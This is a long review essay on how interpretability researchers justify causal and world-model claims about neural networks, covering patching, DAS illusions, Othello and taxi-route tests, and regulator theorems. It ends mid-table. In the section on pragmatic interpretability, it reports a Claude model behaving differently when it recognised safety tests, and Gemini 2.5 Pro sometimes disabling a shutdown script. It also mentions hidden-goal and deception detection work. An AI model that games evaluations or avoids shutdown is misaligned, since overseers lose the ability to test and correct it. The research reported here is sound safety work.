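The top rung is easier to reach with neural networks than in medicine. A researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, whereas nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The hard part is moving from single runs to claims about a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching can show that a part is sufficient to change a behaviour, while the word "mechanism" suggests that the part is also necessary and that no other part would do. To show that the part is necessary, a researcher has to say what stays fixed when it is removed. To show that it is unique, they have to rule out other routes to the same output.

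To see how common the problem is, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers. About half could be read as going beyond the evidence. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable. The figure depends on which rung of the ladder they assigned to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

Even evidence from the right rung may fit several explanations. Suppose a network's tendency to refuse depends on two internal numbers, a and b, and researchers have found a steering direction that adds the same amount, t, to both. Every time they use it, the refusal score rises by 2t. At least three formulas fit this result:

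score = 2a, score = 2b, score = a + b

Suppose a direction changes both a network's record that a request is harmful and its record that the request is rude. Researchers can use that direction to control refusal reliably, but further experiments with it can't show whether harm, rudeness or both are responsible.

Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as a set of explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish. A quantity is identifiable if it is the same for every explanation in the class. In the example, the effect of adding t to both numbers is identifiable, but the effect of changing a alone is not. A new kind of intervention that changed a but not b would make the second effect identifiable.

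They compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if the tone and topic of a text always change together in a researcher's examples, no analysis of those examples can separate a model's record of tone from its record of topic. This matters most when conditions change, because a direction that worked because tone and topic went together may fail on texts where they do not.

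### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Every step from an observed effect to a claimed mechanism relies on assumptions about the alternatives. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state them. For activation patching they list three:

- The chosen parts account for every causal route to the behaviour.
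- Patching does not switch on a route that is normally dormant.
- The score that the researchers measure captures the behaviour they care about.

Distributed alignment search must also assume that training the alignment map found a real correspondence rather than creating a spurious one. A high interchange intervention accuracy cannot support this assumption by itself, since a spurious correspondence could also score well. Lin and Liu summarise the general point as "Validation is not identification."

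They give an example from work on sparse autoencoders. Researchers who attribute a behaviour to one feature usually assume that the autoencoder has found the network's basic units. Leask and colleagues tested this assumption in 2025 by comparing a larger and a smaller autoencoder trained on the same model. About a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one, and many of the larger one's features were combinations of simpler ones. Steering with a feature would not have revealed this, because a feature can affect the output whether or not it is a basic unit.

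To find out whether researchers disclose such assumptions, Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on them, though six discussed some of them and four stated none. None included a test that could have refuted a core assumption, although three examined how sensitive their results were. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three did so in part. The two that separated the score from the causal claim were both studies of how such scores can mislead.

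One person coded these ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately, so the audit does not show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers. They again report finding no section on assumptions, and they count either 19 or 26 papers that relied on a score in this way, depending on how they settled the coders' disagreements. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text, so the larger audit adds little evidence that such sections are missing.

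Lin and Liu's argument doesn't depend on these counts, since a causal claim rests on assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs. They want researchers to follow the example of economics, where papers routinely explain what must be true for a correlation to indicate a cause. They also want authors to test at least one assumption and say how their conclusions would change if it were false. They accept that some authors might treat this as a formality. Stating an assumption would not make it true, but other researchers would then know what to test.

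### Launching a whole sequence of events

One way to rule out alternatives is to demand more of the intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, required a single edit to set off the right sequence of events. Their network had a state of 192 numbers and predicted how two round objects would move and collide in a walled arena. They asked what would happen if one object's velocity suddenly changed, and tested the network as follows:

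1. Show the network the changed velocity in the ordinary way, as an input, and confirm that it predicts the new course of events.
2. Use training examples to find a few directions in which such changes move the internal state, and fit a formula that turns a requested change into an edit along those directions.
3. Start a run with the original velocity and apply the edit once.
4. Let the network predict twelve more steps with no new inputs and no further edits.
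5. Compare the predictions with an exact simulation, and check that other edits do not work equally well.

For comparison, they ran the network with no edit, a random edit of the same size, an edit to the wrong object, and an edit at the wrong time. Such controls matter because even an irrelevant edit may change the network's output, or the output may be close to the target without any edit.

Edits along one or two directions failed, but four directions were enough. Liu and Chen then repeated the test on three newly trained networks without adjusting the method. Two passed whether or not the objects originally collided, and the third passed only when they did. Random edits failed on all three. The formula also worked when both the horizontal and vertical velocity of an object were changed, although Liu and Chen had fitted it only to changes in one of them. The typical success rate was 90%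 among networks that had never trained on such double changes.

Edits to an object's position show why the controls were necessary. Liu and Chen shifted one coordinate by between 0.05 and 0.20 and compared each network's predictions with the simulation. The intended edit passed on all three networks they tried, but so did a random edit and no edit. A researcher who had tried only the intended edit would have reported a success. The shifts may have been too small to move the correct path far from the original one. Liu and Chen conclude that this edit failed their standard, but leave open whether the networks represent position in a form that another edit could change.

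The successful edits do not show that the network has a world model made of four numbers. Liu and Chen estimate that less than 3% of an edit's effect remained along the four directions after one step, and the rest had spread through the network's state. The network's inputs also included each object's velocity, with some noise, so a representation of velocity would not count as learned under Li and colleagues' definition. The trajectory test sets a strict standard for an edit's effects, but it doesn't cover where the information came from.

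### Which maps count as simple

Critics can object that these criteria depend on which functions a researcher counts as simple. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would have reversed their conclusion about Othello-GPT after switching the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", even though the network had not changed.

It can also be unclear whether two maps are equally simple. To decide whether a world model is learned, a researcher compares a map from the internal state with a map from the input. Both may be linear, but the one that starts from more numbers has more weights to adjust. For such cases, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the trained layers with a random function whose output has the same size, as a control. If no simple map can recover the world model from this output, the trained layers have probably done something that matters.

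Harding treats a probe as a stand-in for the way later layers might read the state, so it should resemble something those layers could plausibly do. Harding proposes preferring linear probes, and the smallest ones that succeed, but allows exceptions to both rules and leaves the question of which probes to use partly open. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they map brain activity to computational models. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that some neuroscientists find arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others find the restriction to linear maps unnecessary.

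The right choice may also depend on the researcher's goal. Joshi and colleagues note that sorting states into two classes requires much less precision than editing a single piece of knowledge. A map that mixes several variables together may be good enough for sorting but useless for editing.

The objection shows that any claim about a world model depends on which class of maps is allowed. Those who rely on interventions alone face the same problem, because they also have to say which alignment maps they allow. With no restriction, almost any network would match almost any algorithm. Both sides can make the choice less arbitrary by fixing the class of maps before the experiment and checking whether the results hold for inputs that were not used to find the map.

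Geiger, Harding and Icard describe such a check for a child who has solved the two-pairs puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child really has a general variable for "same", it should also work for a pair of arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the variable represents, at best, sameness within a limited range of objects. In 2025, Huang and colleagues ran a comparable check on language models, using tasks such as judging whether a price lies between two others. They located the relevant variables using only linear maps, and found that these helped to predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the task changed, for instance when the price was in Turkish lira.

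## The view that behaviour or practical use should decide

A network can do well at a task and still fail when the task changes slightly. Some researchers therefore test world models by behaviour alone, putting the network in situations that only an accurate model of the world would handle correctly. Others, including a team at Google DeepMind, do change networks' internal states, but judge such work by whether it solves a practical problem.

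### Different routes to the same place

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Examples include board games, where the states are positions, and street maps, where the state of a trip is the current intersection and the destination.

Researchers often check whether a network's top prediction is a legal next move, but this can reveal very little. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game like Connect Four on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of states because each column stays open until it fills up.

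Their own tests build on a theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode, which says that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves, possibly a long one, is legal from one and illegal from the other. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network accepts the right continuations after each. A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the main experiments.

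Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers that had learned to give directions in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers generated turn-by-turn routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. One network learned from shortest routes, and another from "noisy" shortest routes, with street lengths varied to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks through the streets.

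| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression score is the share of cases in which the network makes no false distinction. For the other test, precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

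On the older measures, all three trained networks looked excellent. The first found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But the two networks trained on shortest routes nearly always treated different routes to the same place as if they led to different places. The third distinguished places almost perfectly but still made this mistake half the time.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the map that each network's directions implied, keeping the real intersections and using real streets wherever possible. For the network trained on random walks, the map still included streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made errors. The map they reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were more than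 occasional slips in following a good map.

To see whether this mattered in practice, they forced the networks to make detours. They did not close streets, as Quanta Magazine's account suggests. At each turn there was a fixed chance that they would replace the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network had to find its way from there. The share of trips that still produced a valid route was:

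| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first two networks were as fragile as expected from their scores. The third handled detours well despite its poor compression score and strange map, perhaps because random walks had given it practice at continuing from unusual places. An incoherent map therefore does not always lead to failure, and how much it matters depends on the task.

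The tests gave similar results elsewhere. In Othello, the network trained on championship games did poorly on both tests, while the one trained on random games did well. GPT-4 solved all the puzzles in a set of small seating puzzles, but its compression score was only 0.21. The scores depend on the threshold for accepting a continuation. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a related method that uses adversarial sequences and avoids this threshold.

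### Learning something new

A network might track the state of the world for its original task without using it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, illustrate this by contrasting Kepler, who could predict the planets' paths, with Newton, whose laws explained those paths and also applied to other problems. To find out which kind of knowledge a network has, they looked at how it learns new tasks from a few examples. Any learner has to guess the cases that the examples don't cover, and the way it tends to guess is its inductive bias. If a network has learned a world model, its guesses should depend on the state of the world.

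For a world with a finite number of states, their "inductive bias probe" works as follows:

1. Assign each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network on a small set of inputs with these labels.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the predictions across all the runs.

The researchers measure consistency rather than accuracy, because there is no correct label for a state that the network has not seen. Two inputs that lead to the same state should receive the same label in each run, and two that lead to different states should often receive different labels. Although the method is called a probe, it does not use the network's activations.

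In their main experiment, they trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Even after training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor.

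In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. The program found a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. The same program found Newton's law when applied to a comparison model that was given the masses, velocities and positions directly. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

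The comparison model had an advantage because the transformer had to infer the masses from the positions. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the positions may not contain enough information to recover it. This could explain part of the failure across solar systems. It is a less convincing explanation for the poor predictions along a single orbit, where the masses stay the same and only the distance changes.

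The Othello results are harder to reconcile with the experiments on Othello-GPT, in which editing the model's encoding of the board changed its predicted moves to match. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on Othello games and then on random labels for boards. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the model more inclined to use the board when learning new tasks.

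Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. When they trained one to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. This is compatible with the network storing the board and using it to choose moves, since a little further training on another task may draw on something else. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a system that learns new tasks from data, so they give more weight to what the further training draws on. Across the designs they tested, networks with better scores also learned other facts about the board more easily, such as which player had more discs.

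### From competence to a model

In these experiments, some networks performed well without a coherent world model. Several theorems seem to rule this out for agents that are good enough at a wide enough range of tasks.

The oldest is in the title of a paper by Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator responds to events in a system, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. A thermostat, for example, responds to changes in temperature. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy. Their proof has three steps:

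1. Suppose an optimal regulator's responses to one event sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common overall would reduce the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal after all. Each event must therefore lead to a single outcome.
2. If several responses to an event give the same outcome, the regulator can keep one and drop the others.
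3. What remains is a rule h that assigns one response to each event.

The regulator counts as a "model" because the rule h maps the system's events to the regulator's actions, which is a much weaker sense than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that the result covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and that more complicated ones can do equally well. The rule may also give the same response to every event. If the best policy is always to leave a valve shut, a regulator that does so is a model of the whole plant by this definition. Li and colleagues admire the idea but think its premises are unlikely to hold in real settings. Control theorists have a related result, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, perfect control over a class of disturbances requires the controller to contain a copy of the process that produces them.

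Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the slogan by changing what it means to have a model. They proved that an observer can interpret an agent's internal states as beliefs that change consistently with new information whenever the agent keeps itself and its environment within acceptable limits. The beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for simple artificial creatures that manage a task with no apparent model. The interpretation also depends on the observer's choices, so the model is not a property of the agent alone.

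More recent theorems make stronger assumptions and reach stronger conclusions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that still makes good decisions after its environment changes. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment, and who cannot experiment there. If an agent can cope with a large enough range of such changes, the causes and effects that matter for its task can be reconstructed from its decisions. The reconstruction is more accurate when the decisions are better. The proof assumes that the agent knows what has changed and that its decision does not itself affect the environment.

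Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dropped the second assumption and looked at agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Their method extracts a model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. A researcher asks the agent to achieve either of two goals over 100 presses. The first is that the door opens at most r times, and the second is that it opens more than r times. A competent agent pursues the second goal if r is 50 and the first if r is 90. It switches when r is about 70, so the researcher can infer the probability from its choices.

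If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For P = 0.5 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent is perfect and 0.14 if it succeeds half as often as it could. An agent that can handle long sequences of sub-goals must therefore have an accurate model even if it often fails. An agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action need not have one, as Richens and colleagues also proved.

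The theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules never change, whose whole state the agent can see, and in which every state can be reached from every other. Its assumption about the agent's competence is also demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that for any less-than-optimal agent whose actions depend only on its goal and the current state, there is a goal at which no failure rate below 100% can hold. The paper therefore replaces the general guarantee with one for each transition, based on how well the agent does at goals that involve that transition. Richens and colleagues had already found in simulations with 20 states that their method could recover a good model from agents that failed completely at some goals.

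None of this shows what form the model takes inside the agent. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have proved the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The policy is the rule that determines the agent's action in each situation, and the information may be spread across thousands of these choices. Their "world model" also differs from the one in the Othello experiments, because it predicts the effects of actions and need not describe the current state in a form a simple probe could read. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists the idea that a policy implicitly contains a model among the many uses of the term "world model".

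### The perfect table

Since the theorem of Richens and colleagues depends only on an agent's choices, it applies equally to an agent that plans and to one that looks up every action in an enormous table. Li and colleagues think this kind of difference is crucial. They point out that one could easily write a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. The program would never make a mistake, but they find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. They contrast their definition, which concerns a network's internal state, with the behavioural approach that Vafa and colleagues took in 2024.

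A table of the legal moves after every possible history would pass both the compression test and the distinction test. It would also satisfy that paper's formal definition, by which a system recovers the world if it can generate exactly the legal sequences. But the table would fail the 2025 test, because a new label for one history would change that entry and not the entries for other histories that lead to the same board. Testing how a system learns therefore answers part of the objection without looking inside it. Li and colleagues themselves say the crucial question is often whether good performance will carry over to new situations.

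Interventions and behavioural tests can miss different failures. Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT's encoded board does not show that the network encodes the same board whichever moves led there, or that it would use the board for another purpose. In the taxi experiment, a probe identified the trip's current location correctly over 90% of the time in networks that failed the behavioural tests, and editing the encoded location might well have changed the next turn as expected. Vafa and colleagues add that findings about a network's mechanisms may not reflect how it behaves on new data. Their method depends only on whether two inputs lead to the same state, so it is also unaffected by the choice between labelling discs "black" and "mine", which made the first Othello probes' results misleading.

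A behavioural test can't locate the information that produces an answer, or distinguish a lookup table from a calculation if both give the same answers on the inputs tested. It can also miss a good model that the system uses badly. Richens and colleagues concede that an agent might know its environment well but plan poorly, in which case a probe could find knowledge that their method would miss.

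Richens and colleagues also argue that tests based on intervention risk being circular. They say that requiring behaviour to match an edited representation amounts to assuming competent behaviour under interventions, which by the 2024 theorem already implies a causal world model. That would be a serious fault in a proof, but an experiment tests whether the network responds correctly rather than assuming that it does. Qwen and Llama, for example, failed to respond correctly when researchers replaced the activation at the line break of a couplet.

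### Usefulness as the test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. In late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up this aim in favour of work with measurable benefits for the safety of advanced AI. They ask researchers to choose a "North Star", the real goal, and a "proxy task", an objective task on today's models that measures progress towards it. Success on a good proxy task would persuade the researchers that they had come closer to the real goal.

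Their leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave in safety tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda concluded in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that simple steering had done better than more complex methods.

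The team reached this view partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, which it had studied for much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a network's activations, but nobody knew how much a given improvement on that measure mattered. Practical tests were more informative. For instance, the team had predicted that probes built on an autoencoder's features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was largely false. The team still values autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

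They also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve internal states. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. They then intervened on the input by changing the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied.

The pragmatic approach leaves room for understanding, since a proxy task can be a prediction that follows from a hypothesis about a network, or a game in which one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to discover it. But on this approach, a more faithful description of a network's internals is not progress in itself. The team also warns that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would score well on an easy benchmark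 but miss real deception, so researchers should keep looking for ways a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

Joshi and colleagues reply that judging methods by their practical use relies on the kind of knowledge it was meant to do without. Success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. Methods that work in one setting often fail in another. For example, edits to a model's knowledge can disappear when someone rephrases the question, and steering can lose its calibration on unfamiliar inputs. Joshi and colleagues accept that practical success may be enough for exploratory research, but they want to know why a method works and when it will stop working before anyone relies on it for safety.

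In Anthropic's example, the 8% figure indicates how Claude would behave outside a test only if the steering removed Claude's suspicion of being tested and did not encourage misbehaviour in some other way. Using the result therefore requires a causal claim about what the direction does.

Joshi and colleagues also disagree with the DeepMind team about the failure of probes built on sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind team took it as a reason to put less effort into autoencoders. In Joshi and colleagues' view, the failure was predictable because the training data had not varied enough to determine which features would carry over, and it was a reason to improve how researchers train and evaluate autoencoders. Their own guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, which also need to be checked. One way to check them is to test methods on different data, as the DeepMind team advises, but the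 systems that team is most concerned about do not exist yet.

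## Whether a successful intervention uses the network's own mechanism

An intervention can change a network's answer exactly as predicted and still work through a mechanism that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. According to Lin and Liu, activation patching assumes, among other things, that no such mechanisms exist. Researchers disagree about how often the assumption fails, and some deny that its failure would make a result misleading.

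### A detour through a toy network

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network that simply copies its input. From an input x it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then

output = 0 × first value + 2 × second value + 1 × third value

so the output is x. The signal travels through the third value. The first value varies with the input but has a weight of zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call the second value dormant, because it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

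Suppose a researcher runs the network on a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, and copies part of the source's hidden state into the base run.

| Part copied from the source | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Direction midway between the first and second values | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

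The direction in the last row is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The base state lies 1/√2 along it and the source state 3/√2. To copy the source's position, the researcher moves the base state along the direction by the difference, 2/√2, which adds 1 to both the first and the second value. The second value is now active, and its weight of 2 raises the output from 1 to 3.

For every pair of inputs, the output is the same as after copying the third value. The value along the direction differs between the two inputs only because of the direction's disconnected part, and it affects the output only because of the dormant part. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction from the network's outputs alone, so nothing in its training would favor the direction that the network uses. Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion".

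### Two names in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes it with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second and pass this information through the residual stream to heads in later layers, which copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

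An MLP in this model computes 3,072 intermediate values, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the intermediate values are therefore disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the MLP's intermediate values and one in the residual stream just after layer 8. They then removed each direction's disconnected part and patched again. They reasoned that if the network uses a direction, the patch should work nearly as well without that part.

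The residual stream has no directions that all later parts of the network ignore, so the researchers removed whatever three of the name-copying heads ignore when deciding which name to copy.

| Direction patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
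| Residual stream, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The middle column compares the scores for the two names, and a reduction above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong one. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, and copying the MLP's whole intermediate state had no such effect. After the patch along the MLP direction, the layer's output carried a strong signal about the order of the names, which it normally lacked. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is hard to explain if such directions reflect something the layer has learned.

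The residual-stream direction passed the same test. It also closely matched the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to, with a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS can therefore find a direction that the network uses, but the patch's effect on the output does not guarantee that it has found one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in how a larger model, GPT-2 XL, recalls facts. Patching one direction in an MLP made the model complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. Other researchers had found that ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one layer's weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The illusion may explain why. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is very similar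 to an intervention along a single direction, and that this intervention fails almost completely without its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

Misleading directions are probably present in most MLP layers that lie between two parts of a network communicating through the residual stream. Such a layer receives the signal, so its intermediate values vary with it, partly along directions that don't affect the layer's output. Changes along other directions can alter what later parts read, through the layer's output matrix. A direction that combines the two kinds will look like a representation of the signal, even if the layer has no role in the task.

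### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how the network's representations are distributed. They also argue that the test can reject a direction that everyone accepts.

Their example is the third value of the toy network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Changes along (0, −1, 2) do not affect the output, because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The third value's direction lies partly along this line, so one can split it into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 3 into 1 with only the remainder gives an output of 1.4 instead of 3, so by this standard the route the network actually uses also counts as an illusion.

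The calculation depends on the length of the remainder, which is less than 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length 1, as the original code did, would make the discrepancy larger. But after rescaling, the hidden values become (1, 0.8, 1.4) and the output is again 3. The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because this network has a single output and only one direction can affect it. The toy network therefore shows neither that the test wrongly rejects a good direction nor that it can detect a bad one.

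Their broader argument still holds despite this problem. Inputs produce only some of the possible activations, and the earlier layers determine the directions along which these vary. Those directions can include ones that the next matrix maps to zero. A representation that the network uses can therefore have a large disconnected part, and removing that part from a patch may weaken its effect.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. The MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, on a task where the model gets 91.6% right. They treat this as a failure to find anything, and compare it with about 85% in their own work on the Alpaca model. They add that the measure behind the 46.7% figure can be misleading, because it would show a reduction of about 50% if the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025.

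GPT-2 usually favours the right name much more strongly than in that example, by about 33 to 1 on average. A reduction of 46.7% would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one part of a model, because several parts often contribute to the same signal and three with effects this large would together change the answer.

The criticism of the factual experiments is harder to answer. For each pair of facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on that pair alone and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say they would never endorse this design. If the direction makes the network give the source's answer, that supports only the claim that the network follows an algorithm that returns the source's answer, which is true of any network that answers at all. Researchers should train a direction on many examples and test it on others.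 The GPT-2 Small experiments met this standard because their tests used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

Makelov and colleagues had considered a more favourable reading of their results. The MLP might contain two real representations of the name order whose effects normally cancel, and a patch might disturb only one of them. They think this is unlikely because the misleading directions do not depend on what the layer has learned, and it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating parts contained such a pair. They concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the axes puts the misleading direction in the place of the third value. But they think the boundaries between attention heads and MLPs limit which rotations make sense in real networks.

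The two teams mostly agree on the observations. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search with DAS, they could change about 70% of answers through the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% through the MLP. Geiger joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues as a co-author for the 2024 conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which says that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The reply makes a similar criticism.

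The remaining disagreement is about what an intervention should reveal. The misleading direction is a real finding about which changes can control the output, but it is wrong as an account of how the network copies its input, because the second value is always zero in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues also write that interchange interventions stay "by construction" among the states that inputs produce. That is true of the values a researcher copies, but the resulting state can be one that no input produces, such as (2, 1, 1) in the toy network.

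### Why patching creates unnatural states

Grant and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the reply, proved that this problem is very general. Suppose, for example, that the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

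The same can happen with nearly any other shape. If natural activations form a region without holes or dents, patching individual coordinates is guaranteed to keep activations inside it only when the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Any other shape lacks some combinations of the coordinate values that occur in it, and enough patches will create one of them.

Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first adds the difference between two average activations to the state, the second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third is a version of DAS. The researchers calculated how far a set of altered activations would have to move to match a set of natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Grant and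 colleagues stress that this does not make the methods' findings wrong.

An intervention can create a state that no input produces without affecting the rest of the computation. Suppose it adds v to the state h, and the next matrix W satisfies Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, and everything after W is the same. Similarly, if later layers depend only on whether a number is positive, replacing 5 with 2 doesn't change their output, even if no input produces the resulting combination of values.

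Whether a departure from the network's natural states is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A change that leaves a layer's output intact can still undermine a claim about individual neurons in that layer. Sometimes researchers need an unnatural state, as in the tests of Othello-GPT on impossible boards, or to show that a direction has no effect. Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after an intervention. Such a departure gives a false picture of the network's normal mechanism.

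### A silent unit that changes the answer

Their example is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Its state has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units. Each unit computes a sum and replaces any negative result with zero:

- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers A if the three results add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn a B answer into an A, a researcher subtracts the average B state, (0, 0, 1, 0.5), from the average A state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

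| State | h₁ to h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
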